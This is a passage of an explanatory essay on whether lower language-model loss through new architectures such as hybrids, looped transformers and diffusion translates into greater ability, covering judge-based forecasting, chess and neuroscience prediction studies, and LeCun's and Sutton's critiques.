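The results from the full-size models are consistent with the fits. Olmo Hybrid had a loss of 2.14 after 5.5 trillion tokens, compared with 2.17 for Olmo 3 after 5.9 trillion. On web text, it reached the same loss as Olmo 3 with 35% fewer tokens. At four bytes per token, the 0.03-nat difference is about 0.01 bits per byte. That is small, but with the best-fitting floor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is only 0.024 bits per byte from perfect prediction on recent web pages.

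The comparison used a single run of each design, with a few differences in training settings and slightly more parameters in the hybrid. The fitted transformer curve predicted a loss of 2.05 for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which reached 2.02. That 0.03 extrapolation error is as large as the gap between the two architectures. Olmo 3 also isn't the strongest possible baseline for long texts, because the layers that Olmo Hybrid replaced could use only a limited stretch of recent tokens.

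Several developers have nevertheless adopted hybrids. Merrill and colleagues list Nvidia's Nemotron-H, Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, among others, and say that the largest hybrids use up to 9 billion parameters per token and have trained on up to 36 trillion tokens. The two Qwen models and Kimi Linear use Gated DeltaNet without the doubling that made swaps possible. Adoption is only weak evidence of better prediction, since hybrids are also cheaper to run on long texts.

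### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs a few opening layers once, repeats a middle block several times, and finishes with a few closing layers. It can therefore take more sequential steps without needing more distinct layers. The extra steps happen inside the network, so they could help it predict a result whose author left out the working.

But running a block again takes as much computation as running new layers. Schwethelm and colleagues measured how much the repetition helps. All their models ran 20 layers in sequence for each token, but the looped ones had fewer parameters. The ordinary model had 20 different layers, while one looped version had two opening layers, a block of four that it ran four times, and two closing layers.

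Across 116 training runs, the looped models had a higher loss at every budget, by 0.03 to 0.06 nats with two loops and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. The researchers fitted this version of Hoffmann's formula:

L = E + A/(N₁ + r^φ × N₂)^a + B/D^b

N₁ is the number of parameters that the model uses once, N₂ is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of loops. φ measures how much repeating a block helps, from 0 if it achieves nothing to 1 if it is as good as adding different blocks. The best fit was 0.46, so a block looped four times is worth about 1.9 different blocks but uses as much computation as four. In a test with about 20 times as much computation as the largest runs used for the fit, a model with four loops was still 0.061 nats behind.

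This experiment measures the harm from sharing parameters but not the benefit of extra depth, because no looped model took more steps than the ordinary one. *Parcae* (2026) reports that, with the amount of text held fixed, going from four loops to eight lowered the loss from 2.477 to 2.453. Going up to 32 took much more computation but gave no further improvement.

Training caused part of this plateau. The training signal passed back through only the last four loops, which saved computation. In a model with 20 loops, passing the signal back through 12 loops instead of four lowered the loss from 2.500 to 2.474. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) therefore proposes a scaling law that counts the loops a model runs separately from the loops that receive the training signal.

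Chen and colleagues got better results with looping, but most of the improvement came from other changes. They trained models on fresh web text with 10^18 to 10^20 operations and tuned each design separately. The table shows how many times as much computation an ordinary transformer would need to reach the same loss. The figures for the looped model come from dividing one of their published results by another.

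| Change to the ordinary transformer | At 10^18 operations | At 10^20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| More layers relative to width | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Rescaling and adding the input back | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| The same, with the middle block run twice | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| The same, with a second, different middle block | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| The same, with further blocks added during training | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The looped model's entire advantage over the ordinary transformer comes from the added rescaling operation. In an ordinary deep transformer, the vectors grow from layer to layer, so later layers change them proportionally less. Rescaling the vectors gives those layers more effect. Larger models usually have more layers, which may be why the benefit grows with scale. Adding blocks partway through training helps further, perhaps because a network can't use much depth early on.

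The savings in the last four rows all grow with computation, which is evidence that architecture can change the exponent. To test this further, Chen and colleagues trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model of the design in the last row, using eight times the computation of the largest fitted run. Its loss was 0.03 nats lower than the curve predicted. The fitted curves imply a saving of 1.8 times at that scale and 2.7 times at 10^25 operations. The second figure is much less certain because the curves were fitted to runs of at most 10^20 operations.

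Looping itself helped more when text was scarce. With 100 million tokens and ten passes over them, the best number of loops rose from about one to about seven as the compute budget grew. The best loss from enlarging an unlooped model was 3.40, and adding loops matched it with 2.2 times less computation. Chen and colleagues suggest that overfitting depends on the parameters a model stores, not the layers it runs, so loops add computation without adding capacity to memorise. The test compared looping with a single model with tuned weight decay, not with the ensembles that did better in the earlier experiments on limited text.

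### Added memory and text diffusion

Some designs let a model search a store of documents or vectors outside its layers at each step and use the closest matches in its prediction. The store can hold far more than the context window, and developers can update it without retraining the model. But the model still has a fixed number of layers to process what it finds, so storing the list of moves doesn't help it work out the final order of the books.

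Comparing losses with and without a searchable store of text can be unfair because the two models may have different information, which changes the lowest possible loss. If the store includes a copy of the test page, the model can copy the answer. In a fair test, both models would have access to the same text, either in training or as input, and the computation used for searches would count towards the computing budget.

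Text diffusion changes the order in which a model produces text. A common version starts with every token hidden, predicts all of them at once, reveals some, and repeats until none are hidden. The model can write the end of a sentence before the beginning, and one pass can produce several tokens. Svete and colleagues class both text diffusion and filler tokens as ways of adding parallel computation.

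Producing several tokens in one pass can make predictions worse. Suppose two hidden words are equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles". A model that predicts both words at the same time, independently, gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each for the first word, and does the same with "York" and "Angeles" for the second. It therefore gives "New York" a probability of a quarter, the same as "New Angeles". Its loss is two bits, while a model that uses the first word to predict the second has a loss of one bit.

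Measuring the loss of a diffusion model is also harder. The model can produce the same text in many orders, and adding up the probabilities of all of them is impractical, so developers usually calculate an upper bound on the loss instead. They can't fairly compare this bound with a transformer's exact loss, because a higher bound may mean either that the model is worse or that the bound is loose. When researchers score the common kind of diffusion model on someone else's document, each prediction comes from one pass over the real text with some tokens hidden. The repeated rounds that help the model write therefore don't give it extra sequential steps for predicting a hidden result.

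### Weak baselines, small models and puzzles

An old baseline can make a new design look much better than it is. Chen and colleagues report that their 7.4-billion-parameter model matched the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, from 2020, on a set of benchmarks with roughly 20 times less computation. Compared with an ordinary transformer trained on the same data, the estimated reduction in computation was only 1.8 times. The remaining factor of about ten must come from something else, such as better training text. The researchers call the comparison with GPT-3 indicative rather than controlled.

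Comparing models by size is similarly misleading. According to Schwethelm and colleagues, two looped models, Huginn (Jonas Geiping and colleagues, 2025) and Ouro (2025), have about 3 billion parameters and often match much larger transformers. But each loop adds to the compute needed for training.

Good results on reasoning tests don't show that a model predicts text better. Chen and colleagues describe HRM-Text, a looped model with a billion parameters that cost about $1,500 to train and competes with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on reasoning benchmarks. Its developers trained it on questions and answers instead of ordinary documents, so its scores don't show how much the loops contributed or how well it would predict a web page. Loss on ordinary text depends on both reasoning and memorising, and Chen and colleagues also cite a study in which looped models matched ordinary transformers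 of the same depth on reasoning but did much worse at memorising.

Savings from different improvements don't simply multiply either. Gundlach and colleagues measured the savings from separate changes between the LSTM and the modern transformer, and multiplying them gave a factor of 21.7. When they made all the changes together, the saving was a factor of 7.9.

Small tests can also lead researchers to reject a good design. A design that needs three times the transformer's computation in a small test, but has the steeper exponent from the example above, would match the transformer's efficiency only at 243 times that scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such designs may exist, and that finding them would take much larger experiments than most researchers can afford.

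## What a lower loss says about ability

It is hard to tell what a model can do from its excess loss. In 2021 the researcher Matthew Barnett compared models with people by extending the trend in models' perplexity until it crossed estimates of human perplexity. This comparison fails because small models predict the next token better than people do but write far worse. Barnett later wrote in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that he had glossed over important details, and he turned to excess loss instead. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) formalized this as the direct approach in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*.

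### How much text a judge needs

Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The judge knows both the true probabilities and the model's, starts out undecided, and multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two after each token. In the earlier example, a person asks for tea 70% of the time and coffee 30%. Suppose the model gives each 50%. Then every "tea" multiplies the odds of a human author by 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4, and every "coffee" multiplies them by 0.6. If a person did write the text, the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of

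0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.08 nats

per choice, which is exactly the model's excess loss.

Now let the judge stop at 90% confidence in either answer, which means odds of nine to one, or ln 9 ≈ 2.20 nats. One verdict in ten will be wrong, so the judge ends with an average of 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats in favour of the truth. Dividing by the evidence per token gives the average amount of text needed:

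tokens needed ≈ 1.76 ÷ excess loss in nats per token

For the tea drinker, that is about 21 choices. Barnett and Besiroglu call this number the model's k-performance. Liu points out in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that halving the excess loss doubles the k-performance.

Human judges miss most of the evidence, such as a model using commas 2% too often. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this by assuming that people need a fixed multiple of the amount of text a perfect judge needs. The table applies the formula to two models from earlier sections, with each DeepSeek-V4-Pro token counted as four bytes.

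| Model | Excess loss (nats per token) | Tokens for a perfect judge | For a judge 10 times slower | For a judge 50 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lowest plausible floor | 0.29 | 6 | 60 | 300 |
| Chinchilla, corrected fit | 0.16 | 11 | 110 | 560 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, best-fitting floor | 0.067 | 26 | 260 | 1,300 |
| Chinchilla with a tenth of its excess | 0.016 | 110 | 1,100 | 5,600 |

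The rows for DeepSeek-V4-Pro differ by a factor of more than four only because nobody knows the lowest possible loss. The models were also scored on different text, so the table can't be used to rank them.

Turning such lengths into a forecast requires deciding how much text a model must produce without being detected. Barnett and Besiroglu asked colleagues at Epoch, an AI research organisation, to guess this length and how many times slower people are than a perfect judge. The middle 70% of their distribution ran from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length, and from about 10 to 290 times for the slowness. The easiest combination, the shortest text and the slowest people, requires an excess of no more than 0.16 nats. Chinchilla had already reached that in 2022, although it could not replace human workers. The hardest combination, the longest text and the fastest people, requires 0.00012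 nats, about 1,300 times less than Chinchilla's excess. By the corrected scaling law, that would take more than 10^17 times as much computation as Chinchilla used.

Experiments could narrow the range. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to say, quickly and accurately, when they are 90% sure who wrote it. Another weakness of the method is that developers measure loss on text that people wrote, while the judge reads text in which every token follows the model's own earlier tokens. If small errors lead the model into passages unlike anything a person would write, the judge will identify the model sooner than the formula predicts.

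### From passing as human to exceeding humans

The direct approach assumes that a system nobody can distinguish from a competent person is at least as competent as that person. Barnett and Besiroglu illustrate this with a chess model that a grandmaster needs 250 moves, on average, to distinguish from other grandmasters. Most games end well before that, so the model must play at about grandmaster level.

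The assumption that a model can do the work if it can predict the text is sound for chess, where the moves are the whole of the work. It also holds for proofs and programs, as long as a judge can check them. It is weaker for scientific papers, because a perfect predictor would write a results section with plausible numbers even though nobody had run the experiment, and a judge with only the text couldn't tell.

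The method gives an upper limit on how hard human-level work is, because a model can be good at a task without resembling a person. A strong Go program, for example, plays moves that no human would. In a review of the method, Sempere similarly argues that being indistinguishable from people is sufficient for a model to transform the economy, but not necessary.

The argument gives no bound on superhuman ability. If the excess loss were zero and the model sampled each token from its predicted probabilities, its output would follow the same distribution as human text. It would contain brilliant and mediocre proofs in the same proportions as people write them. Such a model could still work faster than a person and cover more subjects, and its internal calculations might be ones no person could do. Getting better work from it than people produce requires using its predictions differently, for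 example by always taking the most likely answer or by treating the probabilities as a forecast.

### Whether loss tracks benchmark scores

The formula for the judge doesn't involve any particular task, so researchers have also looked for a direct relation between loss and benchmark scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites several studies that treat a model's scores as a function of its loss instead of its data and computation, including one by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues and one by Yuzhen Huang and colleagues, both from 2024. It highlights a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to ability across changes in scale, training settings, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the training data stays the same.

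Two models with the same average loss can have different abilities if they were trained on different data. A model trained mostly on code and one trained mostly on novels could have the same average loss on a mixture of the two, but only the first could write a program. Loss is therefore more useful for comparing successive versions of one developer's model than for comparing models from rival developers, who use different data.

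The relation between loss and ability can disappear even when networks are trained on the same data. Schaeffer and Koyejo's 85 networks differed only in their tokenizers, and the networks' bits per byte barely correlated with their scores. The two results may be compatible, because networks of the same size trained on the same text probably differ little in how well they predict. Over such a narrow range, other effects of the tokenizer can easily hide a real trend.

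Forecasting scores is harder than ranking models, because the relation between loss and score has to hold for models larger than any yet trained. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published attempts to predict the scores of larger models from the losses of smaller ones. Scores closely followed a straight line, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely alter the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* lists studies in which scores jumped suddenly, fell as models grew, or followed a U-shape.

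Some of the sudden jumps come from how testers count successes. For example, a model may have the same probability of getting each step of a task right, but testers count a success only when all the steps are right.

| Probability of each correct step | Loss per step (bits) | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 11% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 35% | almost 0% |
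| 99% | 0.014 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 99% | 90% |

Between the last two rows, the loss per step falls by only 0.013 bits, but success on the long task rises from 37% to 90%. A small reduction near the floor can therefore greatly improve success on long tasks, if it occurs on the steps that matter. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that better metrics remove some, but not all, of the irregularity in scores.

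Average loss also hides differences between tasks. Majumdar argues that missing information gives each task its own ceiling. He compared the best scores on many benchmarks with how close together the top five models scored. On mathematics benchmarks where the top models had similar scores, the best scores were nearly perfect. On most writing benchmarks, the top models also had similar scores, but these were well below the maximum. This fits his theory, although writing scores also depend on graders who may disagree. A fall in average loss could come mostly from tasks where the models have room to improve, or from tasks that no benchmark covers.

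### One token in a million

Suppose that one token in a million depends on a hard inference, and that a model which can't make the inference loses 4 bits on that token. Learning to make all of them would lower the loss by

4 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.000004 bits per token

With the best-fitting floor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's excess loss is about 0.1 bits per token, which is 24,000 times the gain. A developer could hardly detect a gain that small. If the difference between two models' losses typically varies by half a bit from token to token, the developer would need about 16 billion tokens of new text just to make the random error in the average as small as the gain.

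The judge wouldn't notice either, because these inferences come up only about once in a million tokens, or roughly ten novels. A model that can't make any of them could still pass as human for the length of a book.

This limits what follows from Yudkowsky's argument. A model with exactly zero excess loss must have drawn every conclusion that the text allows, including those beyond any human. But a model that has closed 99.9% of the gap doesn't necessarily have 99.9% of the ability. Common, easy patterns can account for nearly all of the gap, and the remaining 0.1% could contain all the superhuman inferences.

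By the same arithmetic, an important new ability might lower the loss by an amount too small to see. A flattening loss curve, a common reason for pessimism, therefore doesn't show that models have stopped becoming more able. To find out whether they have, researchers have to test the ability itself, on questions whose answers don't depend on what people already know how to do, such as questions from chess or new experiments.

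### Outplaying the players in the training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model can play better chess than anyone it learned from. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of chess games character by character, drawing on about a billion games that people played on Lichess in 2023. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500, which is about the average rating. The training text included moves and results but no ratings, rules or pictures of the board.

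The researchers then had each model play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above everyone in their data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't rate above the players in its data.

The first two models succeeded only when they played the moves they gave the highest probability. A perfect predictor of the games gives each move the average of the players' probabilities of choosing it. If the model picks its moves at random with those probabilities, its expected result in each position is the average of the players' expected results, which can't be better than the best player's. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the case where every player is equally likely to face every position. They note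 that a model might exceed this limit if it could give more weight to the better players.

Lowering a setting called the temperature helped by making likely moves likelier. The model raises each probability to the power of 1 ÷ temperature and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose two players each find the right move 40% of the time, but one otherwise blunders with the queen and the other with a rook. Averaging them gives 40% for the right move and 30% for each blunder. At a temperature of 0.1, the right move gets 90%, and close to zero the model always plays it, although each player usually got the position wrong.

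In this example, lowering the temperature to 0.1 sharpens the model's probabilities and raises its loss on the two players' moves from 1.57 to 2.64 bits, because it now gives too little probability to their mistakes. The model plays better because it stops imitating those mistakes, so here more ability goes with a higher loss. A judge who knew the players would also be able to tell the model from them sooner.

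Averaging removes only the errors that people don't share. If both players had blundered with the queen 60% of the time, the sharpened model would blunder with the queen nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues therefore expected the method to need varied data, and they measured how widely players' choices differed in common positions. Choices varied most in the set of players rated up to 1000 and least in the set rated up to 1500. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way.

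This explanation is plausible but rests on only three models. The measure of variety also leaves out most of the middle of the game, because nearly every position is unique after about 16 moves. There is better evidence on where the improvement comes from. In 100 games by the weakest-trained model, playing at a temperature of 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.2 percentage points per move compared with ordinary random sampling, and by more than five points in some positions. At the lower temperature, the model chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 30% of the time instead of 23%. Much of the gain seems to come from avoiding a few blunders.

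The effect also appears outside this experiment. In a post with the same title, Zhang and Malach (2024) say they were inspired by a Maia program that was trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 but consistently plays at around 1500. This supports what the LessWrong commenter quoted earlier believed about those programs.

The models outperformed the weak players they were trained on, but they only reached the level of an average player, which is not superhuman. The effect disappeared once the training set included average players. Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

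### Recognising the real result

A model's probabilities can be used as a forecast without generating any text. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, did this with BrainBench, a set of 200 pairs of abstracts. One abstract in each pair came from the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. The other was a copy in which neuroscientists had changed the result but not the background or methods, for example by turning each "decreases" into "increases" or by swapping the roles of two brain regions. Random guessing would identify the original abstract half the time.

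The researchers took the abstract with the lower perplexity as each model's choice. The 15 models averaged 81.4% correct, while 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. The human average rose to 66.2% when counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the question. Every model beat the human average, and those with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones.

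Base models did better than versions trained for conversation. Since the test uses only the probabilities the models assign to text, it is unusually direct evidence that prediction alone can produce a useful ability. When Luo and colleagues gave the models only the sentences that differed between the two abstracts, accuracy fell sharply. The models must therefore have used the description of the study as well, rather than just spotting clumsy edits within a sentence.

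Luo and colleagues also checked whether the models had seen the answers in training. A model tends to have much lower perplexity on memorised text than one would expect from how well an ordinary program compresses it. This was true of the Gettysburg Address but not of the BrainBench abstracts. The models were also no more accurate on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online as drafts. Finally, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out drafts and the test items, and it still beat the human experts.

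What kind of knowledge the models used is less clear. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench. A model can evidently pick out the real result from statistical associations between methods and findings, without following an argument in the order a scientist would. Question difficulty also differed between models and people, with a correlation of only 0.15 between a model and the human experts, compared with 0.75 between two models.

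The human comparison is good but not ideal. Participants answered online, and most were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or academic staff. Luo and colleagues didn't ask the leading researcher on each topic to spend a long time on each question, so the test shows that models beat typical specialists but not whether they beat the best ones.

### Forecasting results from after the training data ends

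Later studies avoid leakage by using results that didn't exist when the model was trained, and they give a more mixed picture. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of competing AI research ideas and asked which idea in each pair had done better in experiments. At least one idea in each of the 1,585 test pairs came from a paper published after the model's training data ended. GPT-4.1 got 52% right, about what random guessing would get. It got 77% after it was trained on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and given a program that searched earlier papers.

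On 45 harder pairs about language processing, this system got 29 right, while the majority vote of five specialists got 22. When Wen and colleagues instead used the specialist who had turned out best on each topic, the specialists got 27. The system's lead over typical experts is substantial, but 45 pairs are too few to show that it beats the best ones. It also got 63.6% right on unpublished projects, a score that leakage can't explain.

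The training on old outcomes was essential. Training GPT-3.5, an older model, on the same pairs raised its score only from 45% to 54%, so the pairs didn't offer an easy shortcut. GPT-4.1 had apparently gained relevant knowledge from ordinary prediction that it didn't use when simply asked. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found the same pattern in much smaller models, which did very badly before such training and matched or beat GPT-5 after it, even on results from after one model's data ended.

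In the natural sciences, the lead over experts nearly disappears. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, without web search, on 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology that were published after March 2025. Most questions asked for a number or an explanation, and the rest were multiple choice. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and specialists answering in their own subfields got about 20%. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released late in 2025, so some might have trained on a few of the papers. That would have raised their scores, so it can't explain why they did so poorly.

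The people were also much better at judging when their predictions were likely to be right. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they thought nobody could predict without an experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they thought easiest to predict. The models were right about 20% of the time, whatever their stated confidence. In BrainBench, by contrast, models were more accurate when the gap in perplexity between the two abstracts was bigger. This difference may be partly because Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from the models' probabilities, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate it. BrainBench also only requires models to choose the right answer from two options, which is much easier than producing it.

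Forecasts of other kinds of result fall between these extremes:

- *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4's predictions of the effects in social science experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was similar for unpublished studies, and GPT-4 matched or beat human forecasters. It did poorly on experiments in the field and on how effects differ between groups of people.
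- In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 with a search tool forecast 79 scores from AI papers that had just come out, before search engines had indexed them. It was off by 14 points on average, compared with 25.5 for always guessing the average score.
- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research ideas from AI agents with the directions research then took. The agents' ideas matched far less often than the human reference level, though the human researchers may have read newer work than the agents could.

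*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a July post on forecasting in general. In the post's title, the Forecasting Research Institute says that AI models are probably on par with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. Matching the best people would be remarkable, but it wouldn't make the models superhuman.

### What prediction alone has achieved

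The clearest superhuman ability is breadth. One model tested on BrainBench beat the average specialist in all five branches of neuroscience, and the same model can complete legal contracts and computer code. No person has read enough to do all of this. On a task that draws on dozens of fields, a model could beat every human expert without being better than the best specialist in any single field.

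Models have outperformed the people they learned from by averaging out those people's errors, but so far only where the people were weak and made different mistakes from one another. The forecasting results are the most promising for science, because nobody knew the answers when the models were trained. In those results, models did better than ordinary specialists on some kinds of question, usually when choosing between two options, and sometimes only after extra training.

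None of these experiments shows a model trained only to predict text producing a proof, design or theory beyond the abilities of the leading experts in a field. Systems that were also trained with reinforcement learning can't show whether prediction alone would be enough to produce such work. A lower loss makes such abilities possible, but even a loss very close to the floor wouldn't prove that a model had them.

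## Whether very large gains need a new architecture

Several well-known researchers argue that language models won't reach the highest levels of ability however large they become. People often sum this up as saying that AI needs a new architecture, but the critics are asking for different changes:

- A new network would do different calculations in each forward pass. This is what "architecture" has meant in the comparisons so far.
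- A new training objective would reward the network for something other than predicting human text.
- Learning after deployment would keep changing the model's parameters while people use it.
- More computation per answer would let the finished model take more steps before it replies.

A developer can make any of these changes without the others. Reinforcement learning already changes the objective and chains of thought add computation, and neither requires a different network. So even if predicting text isn't enough, that doesn't mean that transformers must be replaced.

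### LeCun on the physical world

Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun dismissed the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence as "complete BS". He said language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". LeCun won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks that process images. He has left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative to language models.

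LeCun wants to build world models, which take the current state of the world and an imagined action and predict the state that would follow. A machine can plan by trying out actions in the model and choosing the one with the best predicted result. A language model fits this description only in a narrow sense, because its state is the text so far and its only action is to add a token. LeCun would train world models on video, audio and scientific data, and have them form their own abstract descriptions of what they observe. He is mainly asking for different data and a different objective.

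He supports the demand for different data with a calculation reported in IT之家's Chinese news article *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. The 20 to 30 trillion tokens used to train a large language model are almost all the public text on the internet and take up roughly 100 terabytes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so it carries roughly the same amount of data in that time.

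Counting raw bytes probably overstates how much a child learns from. Gwern (2024) argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that most of what we see is predictable, and that an image usually contains about as much information as a few hundred or a thousand tokens. If a child saw a completely new image every second, at 1,000 tokens each, four years of sight would come to 58 billion tokens, about 1/350 of 20 trillion. Gwern adds that deaf and blind people often have normal reasoning ability, which would be surprising if the quantity of sensory data were essential. On these figures, children learn from far less data than language models do, but that doesn't show that language models need video to close the gap.

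In an interview with the magazine Shaastra, *The future of AI is not LLMs*, LeCun also objected that language models do a fixed number of computations for each output. That is true of each token, but a model that writes a chain of thought can use more tokens on a harder problem, so the objection applies much less to current systems than to a single forward pass.

The evidence from robots is mixed. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reported that in July 2026 LeCun called language models "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as industrial video. That November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, though sorting parts is far easier than running a household. Google built the first version of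 Gemini Robotics on a Gemini language model and then trained it on robot data. If the new version works the same way, language models are a useful starting point for robots, but text alone isn't enough to train them.

LeCun's position has less bearing on text than his blunter remarks suggest. In another report by IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he accepts that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where the sequences are predictable. Even if he is right that language models won't drive a car as well as a teenager, they could still become better than any human at proving theorems.

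### Sutton on goals and experience

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to the training objective of language models. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they can predict what a person would say but "don't have the ability to predict what will happen" (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, 2025). He thinks intelligence means achieving goals, and that a system learns to achieve them by acting and observing the results. In his view, a language model has no such goal, so nothing makes one response right and another wrong.

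The claim about prediction is too strong. The models in the BrainBench study picked out real neuroscience results more often than specialists did, and those results were events in the world before anyone wrote them down. Sutton also told Patel that the next token is an action, "what they should say", and not something the world does in response. That is true of a chatbot, but during pretraining the next token comes from somebody else's document, and training adjusts the model's parameters according to what actually came next. Sutton said of this process that "tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them". Pretraining therefore gives a base model something to check its predictions against, but no practice at choosing actions and dealing with their consequences.

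Patel proposed that developers could supply that practice afterwards. Imitating people gives a model reasonable first attempts, some of which succeed, and reinforcement learning can build on the successes. His example was a model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different, because a computer can work out the consequences of each step, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. He had also observed in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods that make better use of growing computation have repeatedly outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge. He told Patel that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge, but that in practice they have become locked into it.

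Language models fit this pattern only partly, as Sutton acknowledged in a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). They succeeded because they could use enormous amounts of computation, but he expects the finite supply of human text to limit them. He and Javed, his former student and co-founder at the company Oak Lab, call using synthetic data to get around this limit "a big mistake". Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. To produce useful training data with a simulator, someone would first have to understand the problem well enough to write the simulator.

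The example is persuasive for drones, but synthetic text can help a model predict text. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues described earlier, a small model trained partly on text written by an ensemble predicted new human text better than the best model of its size trained on human text alone. The synthetic text contained no new observations, so it evidently helped by making patterns already in the data easier for the small model to learn. A system still has to observe something to learn a fact that nobody has recorded.

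### Learning after deployment

Sutton and Javed also object that a language model stops learning once its developers release it. As Sutton put it, "the weights" (the model's parameters) "never change". They argue that the world contains far more than any system could learn in advance, so a system has to keep adapting to the part it encounters.

A model with fixed parameters can still use new information in its context. A model that reads a company's code in the morning can answer questions about it, but it has to read the code again the next day, and it can't build up skill the way an employee does. Javed compares this with people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet.

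Simply continuing to train a deployed model causes catastrophic forgetting, in which learning from one new example damages what the model already knew. Javed says the programming tool Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its model on a large batch. That doesn't help someone who wants to teach their own copy something specific.

Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" and proposes two remedies. One is to give every parameter its own learning rate and have the system learn those rates too. Most rates would become tiny, so a new example would change only the few parameters that need to change. The other is to keep adding new units with random starting values during training, because an ordinary network has randomness only at the start and gradually loses it. Javed doesn't think anyone could add these methods to an existing model, but he thinks they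 would work for a language model trained with them from the beginning. If he's right, language models need a new learning algorithm rather than a different network. Neither he nor Sutton offers results from a large language model, and Sutton says they hope to do this work in the next couple of years.

Some of the benefit of continual learning may be available without changing a model's parameters. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* pointed out that a whole system can learn continually, and that such a system might combine a fixed model with notes and other tools.

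Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that test whether a player can work out unfamiliar rules, show how much such a system can matter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the company's testers let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress old material as the context filled up. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

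The next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with the Standard harness (a harness is the program that runs a model through a test). This harness lets the model select notes to carry forward. The news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the model scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's features for managing context. The 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing developers. The difference between the scores shows that a model with a good enough network can still fail because its harness limits what it can remember.

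These games are much shorter than a job. Notes might be enough to learn the rules of a puzzle but not to learn surgery, and we can't learn from ARC-AGI-3 where notes stop being enough.

Training a deployed model on recent news would also help it predict text about recent events. As with the match report discussed earlier, this would lower the floor by giving the model more information. Putting the news in the model's context would do the same.

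### Sutskever on generalization

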